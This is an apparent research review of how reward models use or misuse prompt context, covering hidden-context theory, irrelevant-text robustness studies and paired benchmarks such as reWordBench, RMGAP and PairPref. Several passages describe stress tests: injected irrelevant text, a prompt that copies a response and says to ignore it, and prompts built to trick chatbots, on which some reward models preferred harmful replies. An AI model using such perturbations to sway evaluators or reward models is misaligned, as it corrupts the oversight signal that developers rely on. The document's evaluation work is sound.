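Reward models can also do well on personalized pairs without the user's profile. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found accuracies of 70 to 75 percent without it, because individual users share many general preferences, such as clear structure. Adding the raw profile to the input did not achieve the remaining possible gains in accuracy. The label "personalized" is therefore poor evidence that the preference in a pair depends on the profile, and training a reward model to use the profile on every pair in such a dataset would often be misguided.

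### When the deciding fact is missing

Often the information that decides a preference is in neither the prompt nor the response, unlike in the cases so far, where it was there but the model used something else. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's preferences but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was, what instructions they followed and what they had in mind.

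Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. The company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather read something else. The reward model's input doesn't include users' incomes, so it learns to score information about the grant low, and the chatbot stops offering it to the students who need it.

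Suppose 80 percent of users are well off and find the information about the grant slightly annoying, a loss of 1 point each, while the other 20 percent gain 20 points each. The information is worth an average of 3.2 points per user, but the response that includes it loses 80 percent of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the comparisons, so the fitted reward is 1.39 lower for the response that mentions the grant.

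Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. With unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen alternatives, a reward model ranks alternatives by their Borda count, the average probability that an alternative beats each of the others. As a voting rule, the Borda count ignores how much each voter cares and gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that learns a single score for each alternative from comparisons alone can always recover the average value to users, so a better loss function wouldn't solve the problem.

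If a developer adds context pressure, the model still can't use the student's income, so it can only use details in the prompt that correlate with income. Suppose 20 percent of students mention a part-time job, and 60 percent of those are from low-income families, compared with 10 percent of students who don't mention one. A reward model that uses the job correctly has an average loss of 0.395, compared with 0.500 for one that ignores it.

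The convexity argument doesn't prevent this, because the preference does vary with the job in the data. A chatbot that follows this reward would give students the wrong information 16 percent of the time instead of 20. But half of the errors would now fall on well-off students with jobs, and low-income students who didn't mention a job would be served as badly as before. The cue may not work at all at another college whose students have different habits. The remedy is to put the student's income in the prompt or have the chatbot ask for it.

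The preference loss rewards such substitutes even without pressure to use the prompt. Adding that pressure makes the model more likely to learn them, including weak ones it would not have learned in ordinary training.

HH-RLHF, the dataset behind AttnRM, has hidden context of a known kind. Labellers judged one part of the data by which response was more helpful and the other by which was less harmful, and the input doesn't say which. To measure the effect, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They then computed

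r² = (variance of the average scores) / (variance of the average scores + average variance within the ranges)

which is 1 if the input settles every score and falls as hidden context matters more. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. In another it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

Mixing the data also affected how reward models scored responses to prompts designed to trick chatbots. Given pairs of safe and harmful responses, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful one 52.4 percent of the time when trained on the helpfulness data, 3.7 percent when trained on the harmlessness data, and 25.1 percent when trained on both. For one of the new models, using a very low point in the range of scores instead of the average reduced this rate from 32.1 to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2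 percent. Using the low point penalizes responses that the two kinds of labeller would disagree about.

A reward model trained on this mixture can partly infer the labeller's instructions from the request, because a dangerous request is more likely to come from the harmlessness data. Some of AttnRM's gain from extra attention to the context may come from better inference of this kind. This would help on similar data, but it would be a substitute for including the labeller's instructions in the input, which the dataset could have done.

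### Tests with irrelevant text

The most direct way to look for the error is to add text that is plainly irrelevant to the task. Three studies from 2026 did this, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. The words were random strings of three to eight letters. For each question, they collected 20 answers without the strings and 20 with them, two for each of ten different texts. They computed the change in accuracy on every question, then averaged the size of the changes regardless of direction. Since sampling alone makes some answers change, they estimated how large this figure would be if the text had no effect, and subtracted it. They did the same for the average drop on the worst-affected tenth of questions. These are some of the results, in percentage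 points:

| Model and benchmark | Change in average accuracy | Average size of change | Drop on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy didn't change, although it got noticeably worse at some questions and better at others. The affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation between models was 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was somewhat more likely to change, in either direction, on questions where a model's answers were already uncertain. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and more reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Web pages and unrelated questions had similar effects to the made-up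 words.

These models answered questions and didn't judge responses, but the result bears directly on the use of benchmarks to defend uniform pressure. If a model's average score can stay the same while its answers change in both directions, a steady or rising benchmark score doesn't rule out that irrelevant text is changing a reward model's verdicts.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, tested four models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. They added an unrelated Wikipedia passage, either without comment or introduced as possibly related to the image. For Qwen2-VL-7B, on a benchmark about which objects an image contains, the passage changed 2.6 percent of answers without the introduction and 11.6 percent with it. On a broader benchmark, it changed 4.3 percent without the introduction and 42.0 percent with it, and accuracy fell by 27.5 points with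 the introduction. The introduction had less effect on the other models, and hardly any on some of them.

The changes leaned towards "no". Wang and colleagues measured each answer's margin, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and found that irrelevant text changed it in a fairly regular way:

new margin ≈ a × old margin + b

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the objects benchmark, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. A "yes" answer stayed "yes" only if its old margin was above 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 87 percent for "yes" against "no". Most of the answers that changed had been close to the boundary.

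The sigmoid converts a reward gap into a probability, as it does with this margin. If irrelevant text compressed reward gaps in the same way, it would flip few verdicts between fluent text and gibberish and would mostly harm close comparisons. The study did not test this. The effect of the introduction is also suggestive. A sentence calling the passage possibly relevant made one model rely on the passage more, and context pressure similarly signals to a reward model that the whole prompt may be relevant.

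The third study found that irrelevant context had little effect. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to judge whether users' requests were safe. One dataset has 194 requests that use slang or refer to events from after July 2024, each with a short explanation. The correct explanation raised the judges' F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by 0.06 on average. Shuffled explanations, each written for a different request, hardly changed the average score. The same was true of 779 requests in four other languages.

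They conclude that judges are robust to irrelevant context. Their evidence is mainly the average score, which Zhang and colleagues found misleading. The explanations were also only about a sentence long, and short irrelevant texts had less effect in the other study. So the two results may not conflict.

The judges may also have been stable because they respond too little to the prompt in general. Alloula and colleagues also changed the definition of "unsafe" in the instructions. To follow the new definitions, the judges should have changed more than 15 percent of their verdicts on the multilingual requests, but they changed about 5 percent. A judge that applies the same definition of safety whatever the prompt contains will rarely be affected by irrelevant text, so this robustness is a good sign only if the judge does respond to relevant text.

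Among the 13 judges, those that changed more verdicts in response to correct explanations also tended to change more in response to shuffled ones. A safety model from the chip company Nvidia was the most sensitive judge in all four experiments that the researchers compared. If a single trait causes both kinds of sensitivity, training that increases one may also increase the other. But this pattern comes from comparing models that differ in many ways, and training might still increase one without the other.

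None of these three studies tested a reward model that outputs a score, and none trained a model with context pressure. *reWordBench* (2025) tested reward models on input changes that should not affect their preferences. A leading model reversed its preference when only a few words changed. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which is pressure towards less variation, about halved the loss of accuracy on the hard chat part of RewardBench and also helped with other kinds of change.

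Crome comes closest to testing whether a model can learn both to use the prompt and to ignore irrelevant text. It trains models to treat answers as tied when the question is unrelated to them, and its models were more robust to added irrelevant text. This is encouraging for methods that also teach the model what to ignore. AttnRM, DARM and CARP only push the model to use the prompt more, and there is no published comparison of how often irrelevant text changes their verdicts with and without the extra term.

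## How can one test whether a reward model uses the right context?

An accuracy of 80 percent on a benchmark doesn't show why a reward model gets the other 20 percent of pairs wrong. Some errors may come from neglecting the prompt, as when the model prefers a full report although the user asked for three lines. Others may come from misusing it, as when the model prefers the wrong answer "Sydney" because the user guessed it. Stronger training pressure to use the context should reduce the first kind of error but could increase the second, so a developer needs to know which kind a model makes.

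Finding out requires changing the prompt while keeping the two responses fixed, and knowing beforehand what the change should do to the preference.

### A test in two halves

Each item in such a test has one pair of responses and two prompts. In the "should flip" half, the second prompt reverses the preference, as when the reader of the blue-sky explanation changes from a child to a physicist. In the "should hold" half, the second prompt doesn't change the preference. For example, it might reword the request or mention that the user is writing from a train. A model passes an item only if it prefers the better response under both prompts.

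Suppose each half has 100 items, and three reward models each get 80 items right in each half under the first prompt. The first model ignores the prompt, the second switches its preference whenever the prompt changes, and the third switches only when it should.

| Reward model | Accuracy on first prompts | Should flip, items passed | Should hold, items passed | Accuracy on all 400 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
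| Ignores the prompt | 80% | 0 | 80 | 65% |
| Reacts to any change | 80% | 80 | 0 | 65% |
| Reacts correctly | 80% | 80 | 80 | 80% |

An ordinary benchmark has only the first prompts, so all three models get the same score on it. Pooling all 400 verdicts separates the third model from the other two, which still both score 65 percent despite having opposite faults.

Real models will fall somewhere in between. Let a be a model's accuracy on the first prompts, f the share of should-flip items on which it switches, and h the share of should-hold items on which it switches. If switching has nothing to do with whether the first verdict was right, the model passes a × f of the first half and a × (1 − h) of the second. The two shares add up to

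a × (1 + f − h)

If f equals h, the sum equals a, and the model doesn't distinguish relevant changes from irrelevant ones, however often it switches. Someone who tossed a coin for every verdict would pass about 25 items in each half, so a score of 25 on the should-flip half is no evidence that a model uses the prompt.

The should-flip and should-hold halves of the test should contain similar edits. If every should-flip prompt differs from the original by two words and every should-hold prompt is a complete rewrite, a model could do well by flipping its preference whenever the edit is small. One solution is to use the same two prompts in both halves and change the responses. Replacing "for a six-year-old" with "for a physicist" should flip the preference between the two blue-sky explanations, but not the preference between a fluent explanation and gibberish. This version also tests whether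 uniform pressure distorts the reward for pairs whose ranking should stay the same.

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward as well as the ranking, so the test should also record how much each reward gap changes. If a gap shrinks from 3 to 0.2 because the user mentioned a train, the item still passes because the ranking hasn't changed, but the shrinkage is still a fault. In practice, 100 items per half would be too few. A score of 80 percent on 100 items has a standard error of 4 points. Reliably distinguishing two models whose scores differ by 2 points takes about 3,000 items, or fewer if the models mostly fail on the same items.

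### One prompt per pair

RRM, CARP and Crome were all tested on *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected response. *RewardBench* never changes the prompt for a given pair, so it covers neither half of the test. In principle, a model that ignores every prompt could score 100 percent.

This happens in practice with the mathematics questions. *reWordBench* reports that the chosen response always puts its final answer in a box, while the rejected one always puts it under a heading that says "Answer". Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent.

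The safety questions are a partial exception. They include requests that a model should refuse and others that it shouldn't, so a reward model that always prefers refusals gets the second group wrong. But the responses differ between the two groups, and an answer usually reveals whether the request was dangerous.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts collected from people, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Except in the ties category, each case has one prompt, one chosen response and three rejected ones. The instruction-following cases should be hard to judge without the prompt, but again they have no second prompt to test whether the preference would change. Long-RewardBench,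 from Tang and colleagues, uses longer contexts but has the same limitation.

A related objection in *Personalized RewardBench* is that these benchmarks mostly apply general standards, such as correctness and helpfulness, and overlook preferences that depend on the user.

### Tests of one half

The preference reversals of Pitis and colleagues are a should-flip test. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* contains an earlier one, which pairs similar prompts that need different answers, such as a question about the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the same question about additive ones. The reward model has to score the right answer above the answer to the other question. A seven-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same kind of data did so 53.6 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, were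 right 82.8 percent of the time.

The result for summaries is the most surprising. In the printed example, one article is about a woman left homeless by a storm and the other is about a couple who had almost given up hope of having a child. Matching the names would be enough to choose the right summary, yet the reward model scored 47.7 percent. (This was a 2023 model, and newer ones may do much better.)

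A second measure is how often the same answer scores higher with its own question than with the other one. The model got 49.4 percent, but this measure is less trustworthy because it compares scores across prompts.

A should-flip test for models that learn a user's taste from examples can reverse the labels on those examples. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) did this with up to 64 examples on questions of safety and helpfulness. The paper's model followed the reversed preferences more as the number of examples grew, while ordinary reward models didn't benefit from examples at all. The models Wang and colleagues tested did use their examples but mostly kept their verdicts when the labels were reversed, and simple rewording of the input didn't help. Neither test has a should-hold half, which might, for instance, reorder the examples.

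*reWordBench* tests whether a reward model keeps the same ranking when it should. It applies 28 changes to RewardBench that shouldn't affect the ranking, including typos, paraphrases and extra quotation marks. Some, such as the format swap in mathematics, change only the responses, so they don't test the use of context. The most relevant change copies the chosen response into the prompt and tells the model to ignore it.

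Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy. The best of the seven that output a score was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 changes. The researchers then trained a model with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently:

| Part of RewardBench | Standard, original | Standard, changed | With penalty, original | With penalty, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
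| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty made the model more stable but less accurate on the original questions. A model that had become less responsive to everything, including the user's request, would show the same pattern. This may not have happened, since the penalty compares paraphrases of the response and leaves the prompt unchanged. But only a should-flip test could rule it out, and *reWordBench* describes its approach as complementary to such tests.

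### RMGAP

One reward model benchmark from 2026 covers both halves, at least in part. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built 1,097 test instances on chat, writing, reasoning and safety as follows:

1. They took a request from an existing dataset and had language models write four responses in different styles. The styles vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels of each.
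2. A language model read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each one, meant to make that response the best of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.
3. Language models paraphrased each prompt twice, which gives 12 prompts per instance.

Two other language models checked the results, and a third settled disagreements. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the instances by hand.

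The four tailored prompts make up the should-flip half. Any two of the responses, with their prompts, form a preference reversal. The paraphrases make up the should-hold half. Zhou and Li score this half by "ranking consistency", the share of cases in which all three wordings of a prompt lead to the same ranking of all four responses.

They tested 24 reward models and language models acting as judges. The first row of the table follows from the design and isn't one of their results.

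| Model | Right in pairs | Right best of four | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, ranks all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, scores one at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, ranks all four at once | 58.2% | 36.8% | 1.6% |

A model that ignores the prompt gets exactly half of the pairs right, because it is right under one prompt of each reversal and wrong under the other. This known baseline is the main advantage over RewardBench, where nobody knows what such a model would score. If Skywork was right on 70 percent of pairs, the share of reversals it passed, by being right under both prompts, must exceed the share it got wrong under both by 40 percentage points. It therefore passed between 40 and 70 percent of the reversals.

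Consistency has to be read together with accuracy. Two models trained with direct preference optimization were consistent in 56 and 59 percent of cases, about as often as Skywork, but were right on only about 55 percent of pairs. Much of their consistency probably comes from ignoring the prompt. The big Qwen judge, by contrast, matches Skywork's accuracy, but its ranking changes with the wording in five cases out of six. This isn't always a serious fault, because the measure counts any change in the order of the three losing responses, and the prompt often gives no reason to rank one of those above another.

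*RMGAP* only paraphrases the prompt when testing whether the verdict stays the same, so it doesn't test whether a stray fact or opinion changes the verdict, which was the main concern in the experiments with irrelevant text. The main results don't include a human score, so it's unclear how far 49 percent is below the best achievable score. Language models wrote all the responses and tailored prompts, and some prompts may suit two of the four responses equally well. The tailored prompts mostly concern style, whereas the deciding detail in a real conversation may be a fact about the user's situation.

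### A paired test of assistants

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether assistants that remember a user's preferences also take the user's situation into account. In one example, the assistant has a stored note that the user drinks only single-origin pour-over coffee, and the user asks what to buy at a market counter. The preference should decide the answer if the user has enough credit for a pour-over, but not if the credit covers only coffee from the self-serve urn.

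The benchmark has 1,227 such pairs of situations, and both situations in a pair share the same stored preference, request and four candidate replies. Its selectivity score is the rate at which a model applies the preference when it should, minus the rate at which it does so when it shouldn't, so a model that always or never applies the preference scores zero. In about half of the pairs, the situation where the preference applies also contains a distracting detail that shouldn't change the answer. These pairs are only a loose should-hold test, because the benchmark doesn't present the same situation without the detail.

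Designers of reward model tests could copy one of its checks. Before accepting a pair, the researchers showed a language model only the request and the four replies, three times. If the model picked the reply that follows the preference in at least two of the three tries, they discarded the pair. This removes many items that a model could answer without seeing the preference.

Eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, chose correctly in both situations for 24 to 66 percent of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, both answers were appropriate for only 4 to 18 percent of pairs, though the two ranges aren't directly comparable because the scoring rules differ. Even on pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, it usually applied the preference in both written answers. A reward model could be scored on the same four replies, but nobody has reported doing this.

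### A fair comparison of uniform and selective pressure

The two-part test could also show whether selective pressure works better than uniform pressure. The models compared should share a base model, preference pairs, and the extra term in the loss, and differ only in the weights on that term. The published methods differ in nearly everything, so comparing their results gives little evidence about the effect of selection.

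The comparison also needs several strengths of pressure. If a selective method flags 10,000 of 100,000 pairs and uses the same λ as a uniform one, it applies a tenth as much pressure in total and might do less harm for that reason alone. Training each method at five or six values of λ gives a curve of should-flip scores against should-hold scores. The better method passes more should-flip items when both pass the same number of should-hold items. A useful control would apply the pressure to 10,000 pairs chosen at random. If this did as well as the selective method, the selection would not be helping.

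A developer should also vary the share of context-dependent pairs in the training data, say from 5 to 50 percent, because the advantage of selecting them should shrink as the share rises. The developer could set the share by mixing preference reversals into ordinary pairs. Reversals usually come with an added scenario, which would make them easy to spot, so some of the ordinary pairs should get scenarios that don't affect the preference. Since the developer would know which pairs are context-dependent, one version of the test could select them perfectly. Comparing it with a version that uses a realistic classifier would show how much the classifier's mistakes reduce the benefit of selection.

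Finally, the comparison should include policies trained against each reward model, because benchmark scores can mislead. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse language models after training. Malik and colleagues report a strong positive correlation for RewardBench 2, but neither result is about the use of context. The policies could answer the prompts from both halves of the test, and people or an independent judge could check whether the answers change when they should.

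Several studies have done parts of this. Dou and colleagues tested AttnRM with one base model and one main dialogue dataset, and tried five strengths for each of its two attention terms. They judged each setting by the policy it produced. As they varied the strength of the disparity term from 0.01 to 1, the win rate on familiar prompts ranged from 55 to 64 percent and was highest at 0.2. They also ran AttnRM without its verifier, but that doesn't test the selection of training pairs, and they didn't vary the share of context-dependent pairs. Their judge compared the general quality of the answers, so the win rates don't distinguish neglect of context from misuse of it.

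Liu and colleagues report how DARM's main parameters affect its performance, and also tested the policies. Their explanation of why reward models neglect context is a good reason to vary the share of pairs whose preference depends only weakly on the context. Mao and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and RRM on the same data, and changed the share of context-dependent pairs in one dataset by adding reversals. They didn't compare selective and uniform versions of the same term.

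The experiments in *reWordBench* are a good example of the procedure, although they use a penalty that pushes the reward model towards less variation in its scores. A stronger penalty made the model less easily distracted by text it was told to ignore. *reWordBench* then used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers, and fine-tuned a language model on the chosen answers. A language-model judge preferred the results from the penalized model in up to 59 percent of comparisons with the standard one.

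No published study appears to have trained uniform and selective versions of the same term on the same data. Zhou and Li did not test whether a better score on *RMGAP* leads to a better policy, and leave that to future work.
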